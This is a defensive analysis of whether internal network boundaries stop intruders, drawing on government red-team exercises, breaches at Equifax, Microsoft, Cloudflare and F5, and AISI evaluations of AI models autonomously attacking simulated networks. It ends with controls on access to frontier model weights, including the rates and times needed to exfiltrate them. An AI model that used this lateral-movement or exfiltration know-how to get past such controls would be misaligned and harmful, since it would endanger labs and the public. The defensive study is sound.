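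Red teams report the boundaries that stopped them as well as the ones they crossed, which the inquiries into Ames and Hanssen could only partly do. But only some of these tests are published, and the agencies that run them probably prefer to publish the ones others can learn from.

### A federal agency that didn't notice for five months

CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, tested a large federal agency in 2023 in an exercise called SILENTSHIELD (advisory AA24-193A). Its red team imitated a state attacker for about five months without warning the target's security staff, then spent three months helping them improve. The target had two main computing environments, one running Solaris (a version of Unix) and the other Windows.

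The team entered the Solaris side through an unpatched web server, took control of that whole side, and kept access to sensitive databases and applications for months. But it couldn't get into the Windows side because it had no working login there, so it had to break in again with a phishing email to an employee. On an open shared drive it then found a file of administrator passwords left by a former employee. Nobody had changed two of them in more than eight years. The team eventually controlled every account in the Windows domain, the group of machines and users that share one login system.

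The boundary between Solaris and Windows therefore held only while the team lacked Windows passwords. Once it had them, it showed that it could cross between the two sides unnoticed. CISA thought a real attacker could probably have crossed without the second break-in, by guessing passwords for long enough or getting stolen ones elsewhere. The separate logins had held the team back much more than the firewalls, since CISA found that internal servers could connect to almost any other machine.

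Several smaller barriers failed because of exceptions:

- Some Solaris servers had a different password from the rest, but an automated security scanner logged in to all of them, and the team captured the scanner's password.
- Identity software blocked pass-the-hash, but the agency had never enrolled some of its accounts in it.
- Administrators of servers and administrators of the whole domain mostly logged in through separate machines, but they occasionally shared one. The team waited there for a domain administrator.

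The team also followed the agency's trusted links to other organisations. At the first partner, it cracked an account's password, but least privilege stopped it there because the account lacked the rights to access any machine. The team used the same account to find a more powerful one at a second partner, where it got in.

The defenders had chances to notice the intrusion. Their software quarantined several of the red team's tools, but staff didn't always read the alerts. A bug in one of the team's programs sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag it as unusual. Solaris administrators spotted something odd and investigated for weeks without telling the security operations centre. The red team watched the investigation and moved its software elsewhere.

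The agency also kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days. After five months, the record of an intruder's first weeks may be gone, which makes it hard to find every account the intruder has taken. In this test, the barriers slowed the team somewhat, but the agency gained almost nothing from the delay.

### Two infrastructure operators

In 2022 a CISA red team tested a large operator of critical infrastructure at the operator's request. The operator had firewalls between its sites and within them, and CISA (2023) described its security as mature. Over three months, the team tricked employees at two sites into running its software and took over the Windows domain. It reached several other sites through the servers that install software on the operator's computers, because the firewalls at every site let those servers through. One site had a private subnet that only domain controllers, the servers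 that check logins, could reach. The team already controlled the domain controllers, so it went in through them.

The team didn't reach either of the two sensitive systems that the operator had set as targets. A second login factor blocked it from one. When time ran out, it hadn't yet tried to get around that factor, and it had what looked like a workable plan for reaching the other system. The team also thought it could have used connections that employees had already logged in to, on the computers it controlled, to reach any machine those employees could access.

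The operator had strong barriers but poor detection. CISA reports that the operator never detected the team, even when the team staged 13 noisy events to provoke a response. However, the list of events seems to record one case of someone isolating a machine.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A) describes a test of a second operator that ended differently. In this three-month exercise, the red team got in through a back door on a web server, probably left by an earlier outside tester. The server was in a perimeter zone that the operator hadn't properly separated from its internal network. Within a week the team had established itself on four internal servers, and after about two weeks it controlled the Windows domain. It then used a single management server to reach six sensitive systems in six separate parts of the network. The ten-compartment example assumed that an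 intruder needs 20 months on average to get into any particular compartment, but here the team could get into six at once because one machine had access to all of them.

One boundary did stop the team. The operator kept the computers that run its physical equipment on a private subnet. The team reached a database that the equipment fed and a dashboard that staff used to monitor it, but found no path to the subnet. The team also took over administrators' workstations and checked on them for several weeks, hoping that someone would connect one to a more sensitive network. If anyone did, the team's software couldn't communicate back to the team from there.

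This is the best example in CISA's tests of a boundary that closed a route, but the team was short of time by the end and may have missed a path. The boundary also protected the equipment from interference better than it protected information. The team could read the data that flowed out to the database and could have altered it. An organisation mainly worried about theft would also need to control that outward flow.

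The defenders in this test responded only after CISA told them about the web server's vulnerability. A week later they declared an incident, and over the following weeks they cut the team's access to four machines. The team had to spend much of its time regaining access, and many of the sensitive systems stayed out of reach for longer. The organisers then asked the defenders to stop blocking the team and only watch, so that the exercise could continue, and nobody knows whether the defenders would otherwise have removed the team completely.

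The defenders had the most success on the Linux side. They largely missed the team on the Windows side, where it stayed for months in an older environment whose machines had no monitoring software. To remove the team from the management server, the operator would also have had to shut the server down, interrupting hundreds of systems.

The two operators and the federal agency all lost control of their central login systems, which suggests that their barriers weren't very different in quality. The three organizations differed in whether anyone used the delay those barriers caused. Three tests are too few to measure the effect of using it, but the results are in the direction the model predicts.

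### Tests by the Defense Department

The US military has run similar tests for two decades through its independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* conducted 49 assessments. In at least two military commands, red teams that started with access to the network couldn't penetrate further or move around inside it. This is direct evidence that defenders can contain an intruder who is already inside the network.

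The public report doesn't name the commands, explain which barriers worked, or give the length of those attempts. DOT&E's ordinary exercises last only one or two weeks. The 49 assessments covered many different things, so "two in 49" isn't a success rate.

Results elsewhere were worse. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* report for fiscal year 2023 found that red teams generally succeeded once past the perimeter. The exceptions included some well-defended enclaves that had been through several rounds of testing and repair and had adopted parts of zero trust. DOT&E didn't see a complete zero-trust system in fiscal year 2022 or 2023. The 2022 report called trained defenders the most critical factor in surviving an attack. It also described local networks that relied on defences run by a higher headquarters, where the local staff didn't know those defences had failed.

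DOT&E warns against reading too much into its own successes. Its red teams are short of staff, tools and time, and many of their most experienced members have left for private companies. DOT&E wrote that a large gap separates these teams from the most advanced attackers. To narrow it, the office now pays for longer operations in which a team can explore a network slowly and hand its access to the attackers in a later exercise. DOT&E also says that a persistent adversary is "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time".

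#### Flank Speed

The most favourable government result comes from Flank Speed, the Navy's unclassified Microsoft cloud service, which has more than 560,000 users. The Defense Department tested it in summer 2023 against the 91 zero-trust activities of its target level, and again in spring 2024 against all 152. These were "purple team" tests, in which attackers and defenders work together. According to PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for the service, the second test took two months to prepare and a month to carry out. Flank Speed met all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. Randy Resnick, who led the department's zero-trust office, said this showed that such defences work "very effectively" against the latest attacks.

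The published score doesn't show that much. It counts how many activities Flank Speed demonstrated, meaning capabilities that the department wants a network to have, such as microsegmentation. The Navy hasn't said how far the attackers got, which routes they tried or which activity fell short. The defenders knew that a test was coming, and Microsoft, which supplied the technology, took part. The result could still be right, but a five-month surprise test like SILENTSHIELD would be much stronger evidence about a patient intruder.

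The Navy also built Flank Speed from scratch in 2021, an advantage most networks lack. Forgotten accounts and old systems helped attackers advance through the networks of the federal agency and the second infrastructure operator. Slides from the department's information office, DoW CIO (2025), give fiscal year 2032 as the deadline for reaching the advanced level on its ordinary unclassified and secret systems, so Flank Speed is well ahead of the rest of the department.

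### What simulations and insurance claims add

A simulation can cover years of simulated time, longer than any red team can spend. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulations described earlier supported dividing the network, in a model where defenders also cleaned the enclaves regularly. The results depend on the attacker, though. The simulated attackers mostly had to wait for a new software flaw, whereas a leading state may already have several that no defender knows about.

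CISA's teams also used few software flaws after getting in. They moved through the networks using valid passwords, stolen keys and the organisations' own administration tools, which patching doesn't remove. The Lincoln Laboratory simulation can include trusted logins, but only those its user knows about. These simulations are therefore better for comparing two designs than for predicting how long either would resist a particular government.

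Attack graphs come closest to testing whether a boundary closes a route completely. Given an accurate map of the network, software can search every listed step and show that no sequence of them leads from the laptops to the model store. But the map may be wrong or incomplete. During SILENTSHIELD, the agency discovered that several firewalls on the Solaris side were misconfigured or switched off, and that nobody had remembered the password file on the shared drive. A graph based on the agency's own documents would probably have missed both problems. It would also omit any software flaw that only the attacker knew about.

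In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were about six times less likely to have a cyber incident than companies that didn't. The difference was only about 1.4 times for a second login factor, and only where companies required it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

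Such figures can't isolate the effect of segmentation. A company that configures its servers carefully probably does many other things well, and the comparison counts incidents rather than how far each intruder got. Insurance data are especially weak on espionage, because companies file claims when they notice an attack and lose money, as happens with extortion and fraud. If a foreign service copied a company's research for two years without being noticed, that company would be counted as having had no incident.

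### What does AI do to crossing speed?

All the exercises so far used human attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks to measure how far AI models get on their own. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

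In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, it completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers have released more capable models since.

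A well-funded attacker can also get more progress from the same model by paying for more computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their results improved by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no observed plateau.

Suppose AI made crossings ten times faster in the ten-compartment lab, raising *λ* from 0.05 to 0.5 a month. If defenders still took ten months on average to expel the intruder, the expected share of the other compartments reached would rise from 33 to 83 per cent. To bring it back to 33 per cent, they would have to cut that average to one month. The second infrastructure operator needed a week just to declare an incident after CISA had told it where to look. A skilled person could finish a 20-hour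 attack within that week, even without AI.

These results are limited because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and the models lost nothing by setting off alarms. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as writing of attacks on "vulnerable networks". An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt could make ten independent attempts on an undefended network and have a 97 per cent chance that at least one works. Active defenders who detected one attempt could prevent the rest. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5 per cent risk of detection, 19 per cent of complete attacks would go unnoticed. With a 1 per cent risk per step, 72 per cent would.

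AISI's results don't show the true risk per step because nobody was defending the network. CISA's and DOT&E's exercises had real defenders, but their attackers were people. We would learn much more about AI and lateral movement from testing a strong model against a network defended by a competent team than from another run on an undefended one.

Working faster doesn't help an intruder cross a boundary that has no usable route through it, but AI may show that fewer boundaries are like this than their owners believe. In another project, AISI had models look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. Finding it took less than £150 of computing. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have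 missed it. Defenders can run the same search, and at that price they can repeat it whenever the network changes, but an attacker needs only one route they haven't yet closed.

### Which boundaries held, and why

The boundaries that stopped a red team had little in common with an ordinary firewall between departments. The team couldn't enter the private equipment subnet because it found no connection into it, even from the management servers and administrators' workstations it controlled. At the first partner organisation, the stolen account had no rights on any machine. The second login factor made a password alone insufficient, although an intruder who waited for the user to log in might have got past it. The success of the two military commands is harder to explain, but DOT&E's other results suggest that repeated testing and trained staff were major reasons.

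Boundaries only delayed the attackers under these conditions:

- A management or login server could cross the boundary, and the attackers could take over that server.
- The same password, key or administrator worked on both sides.
- The rule had an exception, such as an account that the identity software didn't cover.

In each case, the delay lasted until the team found the weak point, and its value depended on what the defenders did with it. The federal agency gained nothing from the delay because its staff ignored alerts and didn't talk to each other. The second infrastructure operator used the time to remove most of the team's access.

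The boundaries that held were tested for only weeks or months. None of CISA's attack phases lasted longer than about five months, while RAND believes that skilled state groups often stay undiscovered for years. Networks change over that time. Someone adds a management tool, connects a new supplier or forgets to close a port opened for a week, and a route that was closed when the red team left may be open when the intruder tries it again.

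## What did internal barriers do in breaches of large firms?

The boundaries that failed in CISA's tests usually had a shared password, an exception to the rules or a server that could cross them. Intruders found similar openings at Equifax and Microsoft, while some boundaries at Cloudflare and F5 seem to have held. Most public information about these breaches comes from the companies themselves.

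### Equifax had little between its databases

In May 2017, attackers broke into Equifax, an American credit bureau, through an unpatched flaw in the web portal where people dispute errors in their credit reports. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the portal had three databases. The attackers searched beyond them and found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get into another 48 databases unrelated to the portal.

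The attackers ran about 9,000 queries and obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people. They sent it out in small batches over encrypted connections. Equifax had a device that should have inspected this traffic, but a digital certificate it needed had expired about ten months before the breach. After staff renewed the certificate on 29 July, an administrator recognised signs of an attack, about 76 days after the attackers got in.

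If a network rule had let the portal connect only to its own three databases, the attackers couldn't have used the stolen passwords from there. Equifax named the lack of segmentation as one of four main causes, along with failures to find the flaw, detect the attack and protect passwords. We can't tell how much of the loss segmentation would have prevented, because GAO doesn't report how many of the 145.5 million people had records in the first three databases.

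GAO relied on documents from Equifax and its consultant and on interviews with them, and didn't verify the company's security controls itself. But the basic story is probably right, because a company has little reason to invent an account this embarrassing.

### Microsoft's stolen key and forgotten test account

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had stolen a signing key. A login service uses such a key to mark its tokens as genuine, so the group could forge tokens and open people's mailboxes without their passwords.

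The key came from Microsoft's login system for consumers, which was separate from the one for businesses and governments, so it should never have opened a government mailbox, but it did. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, customers had asked for one place where their software could look up the current keys of both systems. Microsoft provided it but didn't properly update the code that checked tokens, so some applications, including business email, accepted either kind of key.

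A time limit on the key also failed. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021, after the manual process led to a large cloud outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still in use.

Storm-0558 took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could have taken far more, because the key and the flaw together gave it access to essentially any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online, anywhere in the world. Microsoft believes the group was selective about its targets to reduce the risk of detection. If so, the attackers' caution, rather than any barrier, kept the number of victims low.

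The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, and by March 2024 it still didn't know. Its leading theory was that routine maintenance had mistakenly moved the key out of the isolated signing network, one of its best-protected segments, and into a debugging system on the ordinary corporate network. In 2021, Storm-0558 had broken into an engineer's account that had access to that system. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence that the key had ever been in the debugging system.

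The 2021 break-in crossed a boundary between companies. Microsoft believes that the group compromised the engineer's computer while the engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, a smaller firm that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, through which the intruders reached Microsoft's own systems.

A second group, Midnight Blizzard, broke into Microsoft in late November 2023. The US and British governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It guessed the password of an old account in a test environment that had no second login factor turned on. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes what it did next. The group found an old test application that still had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate environment. It created new applications and used the old one to give them permission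 to read corporate mailboxes. An application with such a permission can keep working even if the defenders shut down the account the intruder first used.

The test environment was therefore separate only in name. Microsoft says its current rules would require a second authentication factor on any such environment set up today, but nobody had applied them to the old one. By then, the company had been advising customers to assume breach for nearly ten years.

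Microsoft (2024) announced the intrusion on 19 January, a week after detecting it. It said the group had opened a "very small percentage" of corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and security and legal staff, and that it had no evidence that the group had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. By March, Microsoft (2024) had seen the group use information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. In some of the emails, customers and Microsoft had sent each other secrets such as credentials. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive to federal agencies, confirmed that the group had also taken their correspondence with Microsoft.

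The January statement may have been true when Microsoft made it. The stolen emails were still useful to the intruder after Microsoft discovered the breach, because they contained information that could be used to get past other boundaries.

### Cloudflare's intruder got into one group of systems

Cloudflare runs a global network that speeds up and protects websites. In October 2023, someone broke into Okta, Cloudflare's login provider, and obtained many of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed four because staff wrongly believed nobody used them. On 14 November, an intruder who Cloudflare believes worked for a state began trying those four.

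The most detailed account is *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, which Cloudflare published on its own blog. An intruder used four credentials to get into the company's internal wiki, its database of bugs and other work tickets, its source code store, and a separate cloud environment behind an app marketplace. The intruder tried and failed to get into the login service, the customer dashboard, the build system, the release system and the network configuration. The intruder also failed to get into a server in a new data centre in São Paulo, even though Cloudflare hadn't enforced an access rule that should have shielded it.

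| Material | Cloudflare's total | Opened by the intruder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tickets | 2,059,357 | 36 | 0.002% |
| Wiki pages | 194,100 | 202 | 0.1% |
| Code repositories | 11,904 | 120 | 1% |

The intruder copied 76 of the 120 repositories to a server they controlled. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the copies had left the company, but assumed they had.

We shouldn't credit the barriers for these tiny percentages, because one of the stolen accounts had administrator rights over the ticket system and the intruder could presumably have read most of its two million tickets. Instead they searched the wiki for words like "secret" and "token", and read about password resets, remote access and ways around the second login factor. Most of the 76 repositories dealt with backups, logins, remote access and running the network. An intruder could use this material to get into the next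 compartment, so the theft could have raised the crossing rate later even though it exposed no customer data.

Because of that risk, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network, and sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection. The manufacturers found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway. This was the company's highest priority for over a month, so even a "limited" breach can take a lot of work to clean up.

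The barriers between Cloudflare's wiki and the rest of the company had to hold for only ten days. On 23 November the intruder added a stolen account to an administrators' group. An automatic alert went off two minutes later, and the last sign of activity came the next morning. At the ten-compartment model's crossing rate of 0.05 a month, an intruder has an 86 per cent chance of reaching none of the other nine compartments in ten days. Cloudflare's barriers would therefore probably have held that long even if they were weak enough to fail within a year or two.

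Prince and colleagues credit Cloudflare's own zero-trust tools, which the company also sells. They hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check their findings, and it found no activity they had missed. They also admitted forgetting the four credentials, a mistake that did more to let the intruder in than any product flaw.

### F5 lost its unfixed bugs

F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of equipment and software that manages and protects network traffic for large organisations. F5 disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for American investors, that a state-backed intruder had maintained "long-term, persistent access" to the systems where it develops BIG-IP and to its engineers' knowledge platform. F5 learned of this on 9 August 2025 and made it public in October, after the Justice Department approved a delay.

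F5 didn't say when the intruder got in. According to Claims Journal (2025), unnamed people whom F5 had briefed said it was in late 2023, which would mean the intruder stayed for more than a year and a half. They also said the intruder got in through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice the company gives its customers.

The intruder took parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about security flaws that F5 was still working on. The source code was mostly stock, since much of it must have existed when the intruder arrived. The flaw reports were closer to a flow, because engineers keep finding new flaws and each report is most valuable to an attacker before customers have installed the fix. Of these breaches, this one most resembles the threat to an AI lab from an intruder who reads its research notes month after month.

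F5 also listed what it had no evidence of the intruder reaching:

- its customer records, financial, support-case and diagnostic systems
- the source code and development systems of NGINX, its web-server product
- its cloud security services.

F5 found no sign that the intruder had altered its code or the systems that build and release it. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5 names two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, whose reviews supported this last finding, but it doesn't say that they checked the rest of the list.

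If the list is right, an intruder who had perhaps 20 months either lost interest in going beyond one product line or was unable to. F5 bought NGINX in 2019, so the two products' development systems may have been separate because they began at different companies, rather than because anyone designed a compartment.

One of the boundaries still failed to contain customer information. The customer databases seem to have been untouched, but engineers had written notes about customers' problems in the knowledge platform, and some of these included details of how customers had set up their equipment. The intruder got those details for a small percentage of customers without entering the systems meant to hold them. F5's security chief wrote that the company's controls had been "uneven—strong in some places and not in others".

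### How much is "no evidence" worth?

F5 reported only that it had found no evidence of access to NGINX or the customer databases. Cloudflare's logs recorded attempts that failed, which is much better evidence that a barrier works.

As a rough example, suppose a boundary is equally likely to be strong, stopping every attempt, or weak, stopping one in five. If the logs record that an intruder tried and failed, the chance that the boundary is strong rises from 50 to 83 per cent. If the logs contain no sign of entry, and there was an even chance that the intruder never tried, it rises to 63 per cent. If the logs would also have missed half of all successful entries, it rises to only 56 per cent, so the company has learned little.

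Log entries are more likely to be missing when an intruder stays for a long time, because companies delete old logs. F5 based its October statements about flaws on "available logs", without saying how far back they went. The Commerce Department had a similar problem in 2023. Microsoft first dated Storm-0558's theft of the department's data to 21 June, but additional logs later showed that the first access was on 6 June.

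Companies can also be slow to correct themselves. Microsoft wrote in September 2023 that its investigation had found the key in a record of a system crash, and soon realised that it had no evidence for this. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. Without an outside inquiry, the public might still believe the original claim. Cloudflare and F5 faced no such public inquiry, although both paid outside firms to review parts of their findings.

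These breaches are also few, and they are as biased a sample as the spy cases, because a company that stops an intruder at the first internal boundary may not have to tell investors or customers anything. There is no comparison group either. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the theft of email from Microsoft. Amazon, for example, derives its signing keys so that each signature authorises one specific action. But nobody outside those companies knows whether Storm-0558 tried to attack them in 2023, so they may appear safe as much because of the group's choice of target as because of their design.

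### Google rebuilt its network after Aurora

Some of the same people had probably broken into Google 14 years earlier. Google's threat analysts linked at least one entity connected with Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google detected the intrusion in December 2009 and announced the next month that it had lost intellectual property.

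The *New York Times* reported in April 2010 that a Google employee in China had clicked a link in a message, which gave the intruders access to that person's computer. From there they reached the computers of developers at Google's headquarters, and then a store of source code. They reportedly took code for the system that handled logins to most of Google's services. Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group had wanted to know which engineers worked on logins and where companies kept the keys.

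Google changed its login system and its network. For logins, it moved as far as possible to tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token like Storm-0558's would fail even if its signature were perfect, because the database would have no record of it. Google also automated key replacement where it could, so that a stolen key would go out of date sooner.

The network project was BeyondCorp, the best-known early attempt to build zero trust in a large company. Google stopped trusting its office network and checked the user and the device before granting access to an internal application, much as in NIST's later design. Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer of Google described the project in a 2014 article, giving the example of a rule that restricts the bug-tracking system to full-time engineers using an engineering laptop.

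BeyondCorp would have made part of the reported Aurora route harder, because an intruder on one employee's computer could not have relied on an open internal network. It would have helped less if that employee was a developer with access to the source code. Google's public accounts mostly describe how the company built the system and moved its staff to it. It is hard to tell how well the system has worked, because the accounts don't include figures on how many intrusions it has stopped or how far later intruders got.

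### A valid user inside a zero-trust network

Linwei Ding did not need to get around any of these barriers. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on software for the chips in its AI data centres. According to federal prosecutors, his job entitled him to open confidential documents about those data centres, including the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

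Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account. Prosecutors said that he copied text from Google's documents into the Notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. During the same period he was talking to a Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own AI company in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

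Ding would have passed zero trust's checks on identity, device and permission. Only the context check had much chance of stopping him, but he took 1,000 files over just under a year, or about three a day. An engineer can easily read that many for ordinary reasons, so an alarm set low enough to catch Ding would probably have gone off for many of his colleagues too.

Google had records of what he had done. In December 2023 it noticed him uploading more files to a second personal account and questioned him. He said he had only wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. The FBI had likewise held logs of Hanssen's searches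 for years without looking at them.

Zero trust still has some value against an employee like Ding because it ties each action to a named person and device, which makes an investigation quicker and a conviction easier. But how much Ding could take depended on what his job let him open, and the public case doesn't show whether Google could have narrowed that access. Least privilege would have reduced the loss if he needed only some of those documents for his work. Otherwise, Google could have reduced it only by controlling what left his laptop or by reading its logs sooner.

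## How many people and machines need access to a frontier model's weights?

Ding could copy Google's documents because his job required him to read them. Very few jobs at an AI lab require copying the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), but many more people may be able to copy them. Read access lets someone copy the file. Run access lets someone start a program that loads the weights, for instance to train the model further. Query access only lets someone send the model text and get text back, as a customer does. A lab that doesn't separate these permissions gives read access to almost everyone who works on the model.

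### Where the copies are

Labs differ in the details, but a model usually passes through these stages:

| Stage | Machines that hold a copy | What people need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A cluster of thousands of AI chips, each holding a slice | Engineers run it, and a few may read the weights when something breaks |
| Saved checkpoints | Storage servers and backups | Programs read them; people rarely need to |
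| Reinforcement learning | Chips that generate answers and chips that update the weights | Researchers run it; human raters only query |
| Evaluation | Test servers | Most testers query; some run extra training first |
| Interpretability research | Research servers | Researchers run the model and record its inner workings; some may need to read the weights |
| Internal use | The lab's own serving machines | Staff query |
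| Public service | Serving machines in several companies' data centres | Customers query, engineers run, cloud staff maintain the machines |

During training, the cluster saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. If a lab keeps one a day from the last month of a run, it has 30 extra copies to protect, and the last few are nearly as good as the finished model. An access rule written only for the released model wouldn't cover these checkpoints.

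In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The chips that update the weights repeatedly send new versions to the chips that generate answers. With a large model, terabytes of weights routinely cross the network, so the lab can't treat every big transfer as theft. It can instead put all these chips inside one boundary and limit what leaves it.

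Human raters only need to query the model, but there can be many of them. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them.

Once the lab releases the model, many copies of the weights are in buildings the lab doesn't own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists four ways to access its main Claude models: Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Anthropic's own. A version for national-security work runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and Anthropic doesn't currently monitor usage.

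Compartments limit a loss because each one holds something different. Serving sites all hold the same file, so an intruder needs to get into only one. Suppose a lab serves a model from 40 data centres, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of having its copy stolen, independently of the others. The chance that the model is stolen in a given year is then 33 per cent. To reduce that risk, the lab would have to serve from fewer sites or make the weights harder to extract at each one, because better isolation between the sites wouldn't change it.

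### Hundreds of people, as of 2024

The best-known figure for how many staff have access comes from Nevo, the RAND researcher whose fifty-employee calculation appeared earlier. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in August 2024, he said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs he thought took security most seriously. He considered that far too many but accepted that hundreds of model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers in some sense needed access for their work.

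This was one expert's impression rather than a count. It is now more than two years old, and labs have changed their practices since then. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists plans from October 2024 to replace standing access to weights with temporary access and to give researchers tools that don't need direct access. Anthropic had introduced some of these measures by May 2025. Its policy's change log for that month refers to a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" but doesn't give the number.

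A newer count would need to separate people with constant access from people who can request it. Making access temporary greatly shrinks the first group but may not shrink the second. Like other just-in-time access, it does less to stop an intruder who can file a request from a researcher's laptop.

### Using the weights without being able to copy them

Nevo's first step is to keep every copy of the weights in a storage system that controls and records access, so that nobody has one on a laptop. In 2024 he thought labs were working towards this but hadn't finished. He then suggested three ways for people to work with the weights without being able to take them.

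#### Pre-approved interfaces

The lab writes an interface, a program for one task, and security specialists check that nobody can use it to extract the weights. Researchers can then have a secure server run that program and nothing else. The public already uses models this way. Nevo imagined perhaps 50 more interfaces for staff. These might include one that scores a model on a set of test questions and another that trains it on data the researcher supplies.

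An intruder who takes over a researcher's account can run only the approved programs. But anyone who can change those programs can get everything, so the build pipeline and the accounts of people who approve code become the main targets. To guard against this, Anthropic's 2024 plans included mandatory review of production code. The restriction also hinders researchers, who often want to try something that no existing program does. Some lab employees complained about this when RAND interviewed them.

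#### Output limits

With an output limit, researchers can run any code on the secure server, but the results come out slowly, at 100 bits a second in Nevo's example. The limit has to cover every kind of output, because a researcher could otherwise disguise the weights as the result of a calculation.

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 2,500 years to transfer at 100 bits a second. If an intruder can open 1,000 sessions at once, each allowed 100 bits a second, the transfer takes two and a half years. The lab therefore has to cap the total across all sessions and all users.

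A thief may also need less than the whole file. Nevo noted that models work reasonably well when each weight is cut from 16 bits to four, which would shorten the 1,000-session theft to about seven and a half months. He also suggested that one of the eight "experts" into which some models are divided might be enough for a narrow purpose. Both reductions together would shorten the theft to about 29 days. The second is more doubtful, because in most such models the experts are parts of layers and don't work alone.

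The lab can choose a cap by working backwards from how long a theft should take. For a quarter-size copy to take at least two years to steal, the total rate must stay below about 32,000 bits a second, which allows about 320 sessions at once. After two years, a rival would be getting an old model. Nevo found this less reassuring, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker releases a better one.

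Ordinary work can fit under the limit of 100 bits per second if the tools send little data. A graph with 200 points, at 16 bits each, takes 32 seconds to send as numbers, while a 100-kilobyte picture of it takes more than two hours. So the server should send the numbers and let the researcher's own computer draw the graph, as Nevo proposed.

Machines that serve the public can't work at anything like this speed. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of answers a day, or more than a million bits a second. Suppose a lab with that much traffic investigates only when its outbound data exceeds the normal level by 10 per cent. An intruder who used that whole margin would need 800 days to remove a terabyte. With ten times the traffic and the same percentage margin, it would take 80 days. A busy service therefore needs a tighter margin, or separate limits on how much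 each machine sends and where.

#### Isolated rooms

Some work may require free access to large amounts of the weights. Nevo mentioned certain kinds of interpretability research, though people disagree about whether it needs this access. He suggests a secured room with a network that has no outside connection. Researchers can do what they like in the room but can't take data out, which also requires controlling USB sticks and other devices.

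In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity was lost. It hadn't focused on physical security to match, but it planned to deploy some systems for running models in isolated environments "in the near future". The company seems to have become more hopeful after trying the prototypes, at least about running finished models. The prototypes are weaker evidence about research, where people constantly bring in new code and data.

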